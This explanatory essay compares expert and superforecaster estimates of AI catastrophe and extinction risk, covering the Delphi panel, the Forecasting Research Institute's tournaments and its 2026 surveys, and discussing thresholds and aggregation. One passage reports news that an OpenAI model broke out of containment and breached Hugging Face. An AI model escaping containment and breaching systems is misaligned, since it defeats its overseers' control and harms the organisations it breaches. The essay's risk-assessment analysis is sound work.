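A catastrophe on this scale also does not have to kill anyone. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, describing it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, "or global collapse of democracy and civil rights". The percentages are therefore only upper limits on the probability the panel gave to mass deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the panel's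 figure at one in five and first describes the harm only as something "that could kill millions", although it later gives the full definition.

The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage every year. Even $100 billion may not be exceptional if losses add up over five years. California's SB 53 requires a single incident, but Saeri and colleagues asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". One panellist thought biased AI decisions in areas such as recruitment, insurance and loans would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. Losses slightly above that level would become catastrophic after five years, even if no single event was recognised as a disaster.

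Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match. They suggest that locked-in authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The levels also don't consistently reflect whether people could recover. Permanence helps distinguish the top two levels for democracy, where an authoritarian takeover is "severe" and a locked-in one is "catastrophic". But irreversible habitat damage and species extinction are only "severe".

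### Why the percentages do not add up to a total

Nobody asked the panel how likely at least one of the 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the percentages, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both the top two rows in the table.

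Some of the risks also cause others. Peter Slattery, another of the study's leaders, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If competition led a company to release a model that then paralysed a country's banks, the same disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

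The overlap makes a huge difference to the total. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If each of the 18 estimates were 10% and all described the same few disasters, the total would also be 10%. With the panel's actual figures, the total must be at least 21.5%, the largest single estimate, but the data don't show how much higher it should be.

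The intervals in the table don't measure this uncertainty either. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the panel, so they show how much the average might change with a different selection of similar experts. If nearly all such experts were too worried, the intervals could be narrow and still exclude the true value.

The panel may have been more worried than most. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. People who are anxious about AI may be more likely to respond to an invitation or to volunteer. Those who assessed each risk had also chosen to specialise in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that their panellists had no track record as forecasters.

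The experts, however, answered before the events of 2026. Axios published its summary days after news that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. If the experts had known about this, they might have given higher estimates for dangerous capabilities, or lower ones if they thought people had responded well.

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that in nuclear power or aviation, risks at this level "would be treated as intolerable". The comparison is imperfect because engineers in those industries have much better evidence for their estimates. But even if the panel overstated the danger of AI capabilities tenfold, the remaining 2% would be a high chance of a million deaths in five years. That 2% is less alarming if most of it refers to financial losses, so it matters a lot that the estimate combines them with deaths.

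### Vulnerable sectors and the ability to respond

The panel also rated 14 sectors of the economy and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable across most of the risks. Slattery told Burnham that information companies face false content, loss of privacy and declining trust, while banks and insurers face fraud, market manipulation and failures that could spread through the economy. Armed forces face cyberattacks, new weapons and hostile governments with increasingly capable AI.

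These ratings are only limited evidence of whether society could respond to a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines vulnerability as a combination of *exposure* (how much an organisation uses or depends on AI) and *sensitivity* (how badly it would suffer if something went wrong). Neither covers how quickly a sector could recover or how many other sectors would fail with it. A bank that loses money to scammers and a bank whose payment system goes down for a month are both vulnerable, but only the payment failure would stop people buying food.

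The sectors are also too broad. Information includes publishers and film studios as well as the telephone networks people need in an emergency. Power and water companies share a category with shops and warehouses. Farming is grouped with mining, construction and manufacturing, and that group received low to moderate ratings because it uses less AI. These ratings don't guarantee a secure food supply, since farms need electricity, fuel and working banks. But a sector that uses little AI could keep operating if AI systems elsewhere failed.

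The experts' answers about who should act are more relevant to the capacity to respond. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues worry that developers' precautions and government regulation could weaken together. A company under competitive pressure has a reason to cut its own precautions and to lobby for looser rules, so regulation might fail just when people most need it to make up for careless developers. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, competition is a risk factor that damages more than one line of defence.

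### A tournament with separate questions about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, had already asked about catastrophe and extinction separately in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a few months or years away. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explains that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

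*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median answers for all causes together, not only AI.

| By 2100, from any cause | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 30% | 11% | 2.7 |

*The last row and column follow from the published medians.*

The two groups disagreed much more about extinction than about catastrophe. If we treat the medians as one typical person's views, an expert thought a catastrophe had about a 30% chance of ending in extinction, and a superforecaster thought it had about an 11% chance. The experts' extinction forecast was six times as high because they thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely to happen and nearly three times as likely to kill everyone if it did. A single question about "catastrophe", like the one in the Delphi study,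 would not have revealed the second disagreement.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that discussion and prize money did not bring the groups' forecasts closer together, as the organisers had hoped they would. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the tournament of roughly 3% for extinction caused by AI this century.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller 2024 project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collected forecasts from 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The researchers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of people would die within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the gap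 was 32-fold on this question, compared with about 170-fold on the first. Because of how the participants were chosen, neither group's estimates describe experts or superforecasters in general.

### Forecasts from 2026

The institute now runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. It also described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

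| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought a disaster on this scale was unlikely because smaller ones would come first and lead to protective rules. The forecasters were predicting society's response as well as the danger, so two people who agreed about what AI might do could still give very different answers if one had more faith in governments.

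The experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because the models were already public.

In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. AI would account for about two thirds of the total risk, compared with 30% in the slow world. Some forecasters thought the distinction between AI and other causes was artificial, because AI is becoming involved in so much that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. For instance, if AI helped to start a nuclear war, one forecaster might attribute the catastrophe to AI and another to nuclear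 weapons.

A separate question covered political harm. The index that the institute used classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040. Readers can compare this estimate with those for mass death, but the Delphi results don't allow that comparison because their top level includes both kinds of harm.

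### How much of the disagreement comes from thresholds

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the institute's threshold is 800 times the Delphi study's one million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say this difference explains why their estimates are so much higher than those from earlier forecasting projects, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The difference could explain everything or rather little, depending on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get bigger. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster half as likely. Raising the threshold from a million deaths to 800 million would then cut 21.5% to about 2.9%. If each tenfold increase made it a tenth as likely, the result would be about 0.03%. The 2026 estimates of 0.08% and 1% are between the two. (This calculation treats the whole 21.5% as a forecast of deaths, which it is not.)

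The 2026 survey provides better evidence because the same panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 1% to 5% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Lowering the threshold therefore raised this group's estimate by a factor of 12 to 62.

But thresholds cannot explain why the Delphi estimates are so high. Fifty deaths is a far lower bar than a million, and the financial bar is the same, so the smaller event ought to be much more likely than a Delphi catastrophe. The institute's experts thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Combining this with their 62% gives

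0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

If they were also thinking of events after 2050, the answer would be somewhat higher, but no more than 25%. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone 21.5%, over a slightly shorter period.

Part of the difference may come from political and social harms, which the institute's question left out, and from losses that build up gradually instead of in one event. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, while the institute reports medians. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the average is 13.5%. Their experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and a few very high answers affect an average most when disagreement is wide. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a tenth of 21.5% is about 2%, and a government might respond to that very differently.

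Some disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question, and it seems to grow with the size of the disaster. For the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts, 70% against 62%, while the public's median was only 35%. In the 2022 tournament, experts' estimates were twice as high as superforecasters' for losing a tenth of humanity and six times as high for extinction. This is only a rough pattern, because the two surveys involved different people and the earlier one covered all causes. It is plausible, though, because forecasters can compare a disaster that kills 50 people with thousands of past industrial accidents and cyberattacks, but have no precedent for human extinction.

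The forecasters' accuracy so far does not show which group to believe about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about long-term risks as the less accurate ones.

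The forecasters' mistakes about AI are a reason to pay more attention to the institute's estimates for rapid progress than to those for slow progress. They are weaker evidence about the accuracy of extinction forecasts, because someone can be badly wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right about whether people could control it. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, when the Delphi study's five-year period also ends.
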